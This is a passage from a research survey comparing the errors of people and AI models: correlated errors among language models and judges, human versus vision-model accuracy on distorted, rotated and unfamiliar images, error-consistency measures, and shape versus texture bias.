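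Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on questions with mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. However, the studies aren't fully independent, because the larger dataset comes from the leaderboard that Goel's team used.

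Agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed the random rate of 33%, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People also tend to pick the tempting ones, so agreement above that rate doesn't show that models share a weakness that people lack.

More recent models still make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses, so any two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open models that averaged 66% accuracy. (This correlation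 equals kappa when two models are equally accurate.) On a second set of comparisons, the three models' accuracy fell to 71%, but the correlation between their errors was still high, at 0.60. Three Gemini models were also more accurate than the open models on the first set, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.32 on the second, close to the open models' 0.29. Models that are highly accurate on one test therefore don't always have closely correlated errors on another.

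Wrong labels could also produce this trend, because they make errors look more alike than they are. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, they account for a small part of the errors of a model with 50% accuracy but a large part of the errors of one with 95%.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it grades, it will mark that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that checks answers against its own will mark a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

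Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own, using nine judges, 39 models and 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA between each judge and each model. Each judge then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

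Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is expected, since an accurate model deserves high marks and also tends to resemble an accurate judge. With multiple-choice accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

This is good evidence of some favoritism, but the control for accuracy is imperfect. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%). But Goel and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models did unusually well when answering in their own words, so Qwen2.5-7B may have deserved some of its higher mark. To show that similarity itself causes higher marks, researchers would need to make a model less like its judge without making it less able,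 which the team describes as an unsolved problem.

Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, Goel's team trained larger models on data labeled by small ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks with two possible answers. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models tended to gain more on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

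### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Data needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Right and wrong marks for both systems on the same items | Do they fail on the same items? |
| Misclassification agreement | Both systems' answers to the same items, with many shared errors of several kinds | When both are wrong, do they give the same answer? |
| Class-level error similarity | A table of confusions for each system, with many errors in each category; the items can differ | Do they mistake the same categories for each other? |
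| CAPA | Both systems' answers to the same questions, ideally with a probability for each option | Do they answer alike more often than their accuracies predict? |

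## Accuracy of people and models on distorted and unfamiliar images

Researchers test how people and vision models cope with distribution shift by blurring pictures, adding noise, turning objects over or photographing them in odd places. In 2018, people clearly coped better with such changes. People no longer clearly cope better with many kinds of distortion, though the result depends on the distortion and on how long they can look at the picture.

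### Noise, blur and low contrast in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet, including GoogLeNet. The images came from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, so people didn't need to know dog breeds. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on a category. The experiments included 82,880 trials and 12 kinds of image alteration, most of which ranged from mild to severe.

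People and networks were about equally accurate when only the colors changed. People were more accurate with every other alteration. Their lead was small on low-contrast pictures and larger on pictures that were blurred, rotated or altered with uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures, one network for each distortion. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the networks' design did not prevent them from coping with noise or blur. But this skill did not transfer to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight conditions were right only 11% to 14% of the time on a kind of noise left out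 of their training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

People's lifetime of practice with rain, snow and poor light might explain their lead over models. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but note that their participants had never seen many of the exact alterations in the experiment. They compare this to a carnival parade, where someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti still recognises everything around them.

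### The model-vs-human experiment

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale for the model-vs-human benchmark. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used the 2018 alterations, most of them at several strengths. The other five each made a single change:

- sketches
- drawings that keep only an object's edges
- black silhouettes
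- photographs repainted in the style of a painting
- pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture

Each person sat in a darkened booth about a metre from a calibrated screen, after an eye test and 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise called a mask, and the person then chose one of 16 categories. Accurate participants earned a bonus. The team ran many trials on a few people in a laboratory because timing, contrast and attention are hard to control when people use home computers. Everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures, unlike in 2018, so the team could calculate error consistency as well as accuracy.

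Of the 52 models, 24 were standard networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures. The others differed in design, training method or amount of training data, which went up to 940 million pictures.

The best models now beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including the noisy, rotated and low-contrast pictures on which people had led three years earlier. People kept their lead on blurred pictures, sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Averaged over all the sets, a large Vision Transformer trained on 14 million pictures was slightly more accurate than people, and Noisy Student, a network that had also learned from 300 million pictures labelled by another network, was well ahead.

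More training data improved accuracy more than any change of design. Five networks were trained on adversarial pictures, which contain tiny changes calculated to fool a network. Surprisingly, the more of this training a network had, the worse it did on ordinary random distortions, and turning pictures by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. Three networks trained with a method called SimCLR did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast pictures, although their training had used cropping, color changes and blur. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations did equally well. Training on some distortions can therefore help with others, which the 2018 results had given little reason to expect.

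The models may have improved because they became better at handling unfamiliar pictures, or because their training made the distortions familiar. A collection of several hundred million web pictures will include many that are blurred, gray or faded. Geirhos and colleagues thought the second explanation was likely for some of the image sets, but they doubted that even CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had seen many examples of the stranger distortions.

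The short exposure also limits what can be concluded from the result. A standard vision network processes a picture in one pass, while the brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones. This feedback takes time, so the brief exposure and the mask keep it to a minimum, and people and networks both get roughly one pass. This is a fair test of whether networks resemble the first stage of human vision. But the models beat people who had only a glance at each picture, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

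### New photographs of familiar things

Ordinary photographs rarely contain computer-generated noise, but they can still differ from a model's training data. The difference was especially mild in ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers built in 2019 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Models did worse on it than on the original test set. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar's team tested whether people would too.

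Five members of the team spent about two months learning the 1,000 categories. They practised on ImageNet pictures with immediate feedback and wrote a guide to 431 easily confused categories. They then labelled 2,000 pictures, half from each set, shuffled together. While labelling, they could consult the guide and 100 examples of each category. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
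|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Person D and FixRes, the best model, scored nearly the same on ImageNet, but person D was five points ahead on ImageNetV2, a very similar set of photographs. Equal scores on one set therefore did not guarantee equal scores on the other. If the ImageNetV2 photographs were simply harder, people should have done worse on them too, but none of the five people lost even one point.

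Persons A, B and C had worked on the answer key for both sets, so they waited six months before the test to let their memories fade. D and E had never seen the test pictures, and their accuracy was just as stable, so memory can't explain the result. More training data did not remove the models' weakness, since FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and still had it. The gap between people and models was wider on objects than on animals. On the objects in ImageNetV2, the people scored between 96.7% and 99.8%, and FixRes scored 89.1%.

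Models have improved on the original ImageNet since 2020, but as FixRes shows, a high score there can shrink on new photographs.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, argued that models can exploit coincidences in ordinary photographs, so they had crowdworkers use a mobile app to photograph objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that models lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet.

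Much of that loss came from clutter, because ObjectNet pictures often contain several things, while ImageNet pictures tend to show one object by itself. In a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that models did 20 to 30 points better when they were given only the part of the picture containing the object. Even then, a gap of at least 15 points remained between the two collections.

The difference in a model's accuracy between two collections doesn't show how far it falls short of people, because some ObjectNet pictures are hard for people too. Measuring that shortfall requires testing people on the same pictures. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that people still outperformed models, even though models did well on existing tests. They attributed this mismatch partly to the lack of any measure of how hard a test's pictures are,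 and proposed measuring difficulty by the time people need to recognise them.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

ObjectNet changes background, viewpoint and rotation together. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested the effect of rotation alone by turning computer models of objects to different angles. The accuracy of 38 networks fell by an average of 29.5% when the objects were in unusual poses.

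*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also tested people. It used 51 objects, including a canoe, a corkscrew and a fire engine, shown without a background. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed each time by a mask. Afterwards everyone saw the pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The models were five vision networks and seven vision-language models, which handle pictures and text.

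| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With two choices, someone who recognised about a third of the pictures and guessed the rest would score 67%, so the vision networks were very poor at rotated objects. Yet their score is close to that of people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. Depending on the viewing time, an experimenter could report that the same networks nearly matched human accuracy or trailed it by more than 30 points.

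The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the networks' failures, because all five networks scored between 91% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only 10 degrees. A more serious concern is that the team selected 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and took the wrong names from EfficientNet's guesses. Both choices favor people over networks. The selection of pictures widened the gap but did not create it, since the five networks averaged 80% on the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, while people with unlimited time were almost always right.

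In the unlimited condition, people had longer to look, but they were also seeing the pictures for a second time, and both names were on the screen from the start. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds isolates the effect of viewing time, because different people saw the pictures at each duration and conditions were otherwise equal. On rotated objects, accuracy was almost 19 points higher at 150 milliseconds than at 40.

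Ollikka and colleagues discuss three ways extra time could help. The brain may need to collect more evidence from a noisy signal. Feedback between visual areas may fill in missing parts. This feedback seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds, so a mask at 40 milliseconds would interrupt it. People may also move their eyes over the object and draw on other parts of the brain. Those slower processes probably start after 150 milliseconds, so they can't explain the gain between the two short exposures, but they may contribute to the rest of the gain.

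Gemini's result shows that an AI model can recognize objects in unusual poses about as well as people with unlimited time. It is unclear how Gemini does this. Google has published little about its training, and the 3D objects were available online, so Gemini may have seen some of them before. Its accuracy also depended slightly on the wording of the question. On the pictures that EfficientNet had misidentified, Gemini was 95% accurate with one prompt and 91% with another.

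### Distortions that are new to the models

The model-vs-human result is open to doubt for two reasons: the models may already have been trained on the distortions, and people saw each picture only briefly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in *LAION-C* that addresses both problems.

They first searched LAION-400M, a collection of web pictures widely used for training, and easily found examples of the blur, noise and compression that older tests had treated as unfamiliar. They then created six distortions that people rarely if ever put on the web:

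- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of a picture with another small picture of similar color.
- *Glitched* shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colors.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the picture in short strokes.
- *Luminance Checkerboard* makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- *Geometric Shapes* covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- *Stickers* covers it with up to 1,200 scraps of other photographs.

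The new pictures were further from LAION's (about 70) than the older test pictures were (about 40) on a standard measure of the distance between image collections. Models were also much less accurate on the new pictures. Lower accuracy alone wouldn't prove that the distortions were unfamiliar, because they might have destroyed the information in the pictures. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one model on 336,000 distorted pictures. Its accuracy on the most severe level of Vertical Lines rose from 19% to 90%, so plenty of information remained.

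Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials with 16 categories. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than 12 times as long as in model-vs-human, and then had two seconds to choose a category. The next table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity. EVA-02 is one of the two most accurate of the 58 vision models in the study.

| | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
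|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

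EVA-02 was more accurate than the average person on every distortion. Familiarity probably doesn't explain this, and neither does a lack of viewing time, although people might have done slightly better with even longer to look. Older networks did far worse. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 20%, less than half the average person's score.

The overall averages depend heavily on which distortions the researchers chose. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person averaged 64% and EVA-02 averaged 63%. Nearly all of EVA-02's advantage comes from the other three distortions, which hide parts of the picture or change its brightness. At the highest levels of Stickers and Geometric Shapes, more than 90% of the object is covered, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used what was left of the background.

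The "best person" column combines scores from several people. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the column takes the top score among about six people for each distortion. With 300 pictures per person and distortion, each of those scores has a margin of error of about five points either way. The best person's four-point lead over EVA-02 on Mosaic could therefore be due to chance.

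GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than the average person overall but worse on Mosaic and Glitched. A general-purpose model that can discuss a photograph fluently may therefore recognise objects less reliably than a network built only to classify pictures. Both models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so current models may not have these weaknesses.

### Where people still lead

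Averaging accuracy over several levels of severity can also hide levels at which people do better than models. On Vertical Lines, EVA-02 had a higher average than the best person, but the best person beat every vision model at the most severe level.

Comparing severity across distortions is difficult because a given amount of blur has no obvious equivalent in noise. Xu and colleagues solved this by measuring severity through its effect on people. They converted each accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and calculated

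severity score = (mean log-odds on distorted pictures − mean log-odds on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures.

For example, if the standard deviation is 0.6, a fall from 95% to 75% gives a score of −3.1, whatever the distortion. When the team sorted the model-vs-human pictures this way, models were usually more accurate than people on the nearly clear ones, and people were often more accurate on the heavily blurred ones. Blur was also one of the five alterations on which people did better than models in 2021, and the evidence for their advantage over vision models is strongest for blur.

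Silhouettes were another of the five, but people no longer lead most of the models on them in Athreya and Malladi's 2026 test. The human leads on sketches and edge drawings therefore seem less certain too, since they were also measured in 2021, against models trained on far less data.

In 2024, whether people were more accurate than AI models on objects in unusual poses already depended on the model. People with unlimited time scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4o on rotated objects but only one point higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a difference too small to count as a lead on 96 pictures.

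## Which images people and vision models get wrong

Since 2020, researchers have used error consistency, expressed as kappa, to measure how often people and vision models fail on the same distorted pictures. Many of the models were much less or much more accurate than people. That difference alone keeps kappa low, so interpreting each result requires knowing the accuracies.

### A network designed to resemble the brain

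In 2020, CORnet-S was the leading network on Brain-Score. It has loops that imitate feedback in the brain, which ordinary vision networks lack. If these loops made it process images more like people do, it should get the same pictures wrong as people. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on their 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, again counting the shape as the right answer.

| Pair | Average kappa |
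|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S failed on largely the same pictures as ResNet-50, an ordinary network, and its errors were no more like people's. The two people who agreed least with each other still agreed more than CORnet-S did with any person. AlexNet, from 2012, matched people's errors at least as well as networks developed years later. Across 16 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make errors that were more like people's, either on these pictures or on line drawings.

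Low accuracy explains part of this. It limits ResNet-50's average kappa with these people to about 0.12, and AlexNet and CORnet-S had almost the same accuracy. The most accurate of the 16 networks reached 27%, which limits its kappa with a typical person to about 0.19. The newer networks' kappa with people therefore could not be much higher than AlexNet's.

The kappa of 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because the two were equally accurate. Some of that agreement may come from converting 1,000 categories into 16, which Qian and colleagues found can inflate agreement between networks. The kappa is still good evidence that the loops had very little effect on which pictures the network got wrong.

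Changing the training images made more difference. When ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 21% of the time. For a version trained on photographs repainted with misleading textures, the figure was 81%. That version's kappa with people was 0.195, almost three times ResNet-50's kappa. However, a network whose answers match the shape more often is also closer to people in accuracy, which raises the highest kappa it can reach.

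On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's. But their accuracy on the silhouettes ranged from 24% to 56%, compared with 75% for people. Over that range the highest possible kappa rises from 0.19 to 0.60, which may partly explain the trend. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks both averaged about 96%, the more accurate networks made errors less like people's. However, only two people took part in that comparison.

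### The split result of 2021

Geirhos and colleagues compared models with people on the 17 sets of altered pictures in the model-vs-human benchmark. On the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. People were still more accurate on the other five, which included sketches and blurred pictures, and there a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly.

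The limits on kappa could produce some of this split by themselves. Suppose a person is right on 75% of the pictures. A model's highest possible kappa with that person is 0.58 if the model is right on 55% of them, 1 if it is right on 75%, and 0.27 if it is right on 95%. The highest possible kappa therefore rises as a model's accuracy approaches the person's, then falls as the model becomes more accurate than the person. Models could show this pattern even if the way they recognise things became no more or less human.

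The results for individual models help separate the two explanations. The third column of the next table shows the typical difference between each model's accuracy and people's on the same pictures (the square root of the average squared difference).

| Model | Accuracy | Typical difference from people | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 20 points | 0.169 |
| Large Vision Transformer, 14 million pictures | 73.3% | 19 points | 0.206 |
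| CLIP | 70.8% | 15 points | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 29 points | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 29 points | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 34 points | 0.165 |

Of the 52 models, CLIP had the highest kappa with people, though people averaged 0.43 with each other. Its accuracy was also the closest to people's, which may account for part of its lead. Noisy Student was the most accurate model by a wide margin, yet its errors differed from people's about as much as AlexNet's did. On some sets, it was so much more accurate than people that its kappa with them could not have been high.

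Accuracy can't explain the result for adversarial training. The network with the most adversarial training had a higher kappa than an ordinary ResNet-50, although it was less accurate and equally far from people's accuracy. The difference in kappa is small, and similar networks can vary by about 0.03, since a second ResNet-50 without adversarial training had a kappa of only 0.178. But across the five networks in the series, kappa rose with each increase in adversarial training, from 0.178 to 0.240. Some training can evidently make a network's errors more like people's without making it more accurate.

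Most of the models misclassified much the same sketches as each other, whatever their design, while people got different ones wrong. The exceptions were a few models trained on very large datasets, including CLIP, which were the first Geirhos and colleagues had found whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

Four years later, Li and colleagues calculated kappa for the pictures they had altered with mosaics, stickers and other unfamiliar distortions. Kappa between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as in 2021, even though the best models now matched or beat the best people. Li and colleagues concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

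That conclusion is plausible, but kappa is weak evidence for it here. On Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-02 was right on 94% of the pictures and the average person on 53%. With those accuracies, kappa can't exceed 0.14 whatever method the model uses. Only one person saw each picture, so we also can't measure agreement between people for comparison.

### Ranking distortions by their difficulty for people

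The 2021 averages combine mild and severe distortions. In 2026, Xu and colleagues separated them, using 14 of the 17 picture sets and the severity score described earlier. They looked for natural groups among the scores by fitting overlapping bell curves to them. Four curves did best on standard criteria, which penalise unnecessary curves.

| Range | People's accuracy | People's errors |
|---|---|---|
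| Reference | About as high as on clear pictures | Too few to compare well |
| Near | Moderately lower | Often on the same pictures, with the same wrong answer |
| Far | Much lower | Differ more from person to person |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Little in common |

In the near range, distortion seems to make most people misidentify pictures that were already a little ambiguous. In the far range, people still share some errors, but their errors vary more from person to person. Shared wrong answers disappear faster than agreement about which pictures are hard.

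The team tested 31 models: 13 convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50), 9 models labelled Vision Transformers, and 9 vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP. For each model and distortion, the team averaged kappa and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people.

In the near range, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than Vision Transformers. In the far range, vision-language models and Vision Transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of Vision Transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract and results both support the order given here.) In both ranges, people's errors matched each other's more closely than any model's errors matched people's.

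This reversal matters to anyone who wants a model that errs like people, because a convolutional network might look like a good choice in tests with slight blur and a poor one in tests with heavy blur. On heavily blurred and very noisy pictures, the kappa between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Vision-language models did unusually well on heavy blur, and Vision Transformers did best on pictures with smeared and displaced details.

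Unequal accuracy probably contributes to the reversal. Vision Transformers were often more accurate than people on mildly distorted pictures, while convolutional networks did very badly on heavily blurred ones. This limited how high each family's kappa could be in the range where it ranked last. Misclassification agreement doesn't have this limit because it uses only the pictures that both the person and the model got wrong. Convolutional networks scored very low on it for every distortion in the far range, which suggests that they do misread severely distorted pictures differently from people.

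Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether design or training explains the differences between families of models. The convolutional networks had learned from about a million ImageNet pictures, and the CLIP models from at least hundreds of millions of captioned ones. The groups also don't fully separate the designs, because the team counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the Vision Transformers.

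### Chatbots and silhouettes

The newest models in these comparisons are the general-purpose ones behind chatbots. Athreya and Malladi tested 23 of them on silhouettes, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Four were more accurate than people, and each of the four had a kappa with people of at least 0.489, the average kappa between people.

The highest kappas between models and people were 0.54 to 0.59. These are above the average for two people but within the range for individual pairs, which was 0.15 to 0.81. The person whose errors were most typical of the group had a kappa of 0.62 with the other nine. The models with the highest kappas therefore resembled the group about as closely as its most typical members did.

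Athreya and Malladi also show that kappa can be calculated from the covariance between whether a model gets each silhouette right and the share of people who do. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so a model with a high kappa tends to get wrong the silhouettes that many people get wrong. The corresponding correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, which led the four, and 0.53 for SigLIP, a smaller vision-language model that was also more accurate than people.

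Accuracy puts some limit on kappa, although the paper argues that it leaves kappa free to vary. People averaged 72% on these silhouettes, so a model with more than about 89% accuracy can't reach the human kappa of 0.489, whichever silhouettes it gets wrong. Some of the 30 models that beat people in accuracy but fell short of that kappa may have been too accurate to reach it. However, several of them were about as accurate as the four models with the highest kappa, so accuracy can't explain why their errors were less human-like.

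Models that make human-like errors on silhouettes are also not reliably human-like on other tasks. In one task, people and models saw three colors and chose the one least like the other two. Another used three objects instead of colors, and a third was to count the colors in a chart. Athreya and Malladi ranked the models by how human-like they were on each task, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.15 to 0.62.

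### Easy and hard items in spatial reasoning

Vision models still make many errors that people would not make on tasks that require reasoning about space in a picture, rather than just naming a silhouette. *StateSight* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with 30 people on each of three tasks that involve working out a spatial arrangement from a picture. Of the 19 items that people found easy, both models solved eight, only one model solved six, and neither solved five.

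A person checking either model could probably catch its errors on those 19 items. A second model would help less, because both models missed five of the 11 items that at least one of them missed. The numbers are small, and people and the models were not equally accurate, so these results reflect a weakness in spatial reasoning more than a difference that remains at equal accuracy.

Overall accuracy also poorly predicts which model will solve a particular hard item. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) examines the two hardest items in a test of ten vision-language models. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, seventh in overall accuracy, solved the one about symmetry, and only GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked fourth, solved the one about finding a path. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were among the eight models that missed both.

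Six of the nine wrong answers to the path question were identical. The question introduced a change to the picture, and the six models answered as if nothing had changed. Their matching answers are much weaker evidence than six independent answers would be. People might well make the same mistake, so the shared answer alone doesn't show that the error is specific to machines.

### Errors in describing a scene

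A description can contain more kinds of error than a label. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares nine models released between 2017 and 2025, using 100 everyday photographs and 100 pictures of complicated social situations from films. Twenty people described each picture, and another 50 voted for the best description, which became the standard. Language models then scored how close the other descriptions came to it in meaning.

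For a picture of a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse vaccinates him, the 2017 model mentioned only a boy in a baseball hat and a man. On pictures from films, the four older models scored below the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the highest-ranked ones. These newer models did similarly well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so familiarity with the films doesn't explain their scores.

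Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the models' errors into five types. The last column gives the average similarity to the best human description when an error of that type was present. When none of these errors was present, the average was 0.71.

| Error | Meaning | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model misses an important object | 0.405 |
| Recognition | It gives an object the wrong name | 0.411 |
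| Hallucination | It mentions something that isn't there | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | It recognises an important object but leaves it out | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | It relies on different parts of the picture from people | 0.560 |

The newer models rarely made the first four types of error, though Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun. Only spatial dependence remained common. To measure it, the researchers covered a third of the picture at a time and checked how much each description changed. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, the two were probably relying on different parts of the picture.

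This is a difference in method more than a mistake, since a model can rely on another part of the picture and still describe the scene correctly. The measure is also rough, because each picture had only three covered versions, and a correlation calculated from three values can change greatly when one of them does.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Murlidaran and Eckstein classified only the models' errors. A person and a model could score equally well even if the person omits an important object and the model misnames one. Sorting the errors in the lower-ranked human descriptions into the same five types would show whether this happens.

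## Causes of the difference in visual errors

If blur lowers a model's accuracy more than people's, the model probably relies more on the fine detail that blur removes. Xu and colleagues use this reasoning to infer which features models depend on. In their experiments, models' accuracy varied more than people's across kinds of distortion, so models seem to depend more heavily on features that particular distortions destroy. Researchers disagree about what those features are and why models learn them.

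### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur, and either might be enough to identify it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested which one people and networks use. Its *cue-conflict test* uses pictures whose shape and texture conflict, which later studies reused. The researchers made them with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, by combining 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures. One result was a cat with the skin of an elephant. They told people to click on the object they saw, without mentioning shape or texture.

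*Shape bias* is the share of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet and 22% for ResNet-50.

One possible reason is that networks can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shapes. BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, BagNet-9 scored 10% and ResNet-50 scored 79%.

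The test itself has problems. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the textures often contain recognisable parts of objects and cover the background as well as the object. In addition, people answered by clicking icons showing each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Many of the pictures are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. Agreement between participants, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have named the shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

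Kim and colleagues also object to how shape bias is calculated. A network that names the shape of 8% of the pictures and the texture of 2% has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. The measured bias also depends on which answers are allowed. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, standard networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, which implies a shape bias of 16%. When the researchers allowed only a preselected set of categories, the networks named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, which implies a shape bias of 40%.

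Burgert's team removed one kind of information at a time, instead of using conflicting pictures, and measured how much of their accuracy 20 people and various networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, using larger tiles for overall shape and smaller ones for local shape, such as the parts of an object.

| Information disrupted | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
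|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Color | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

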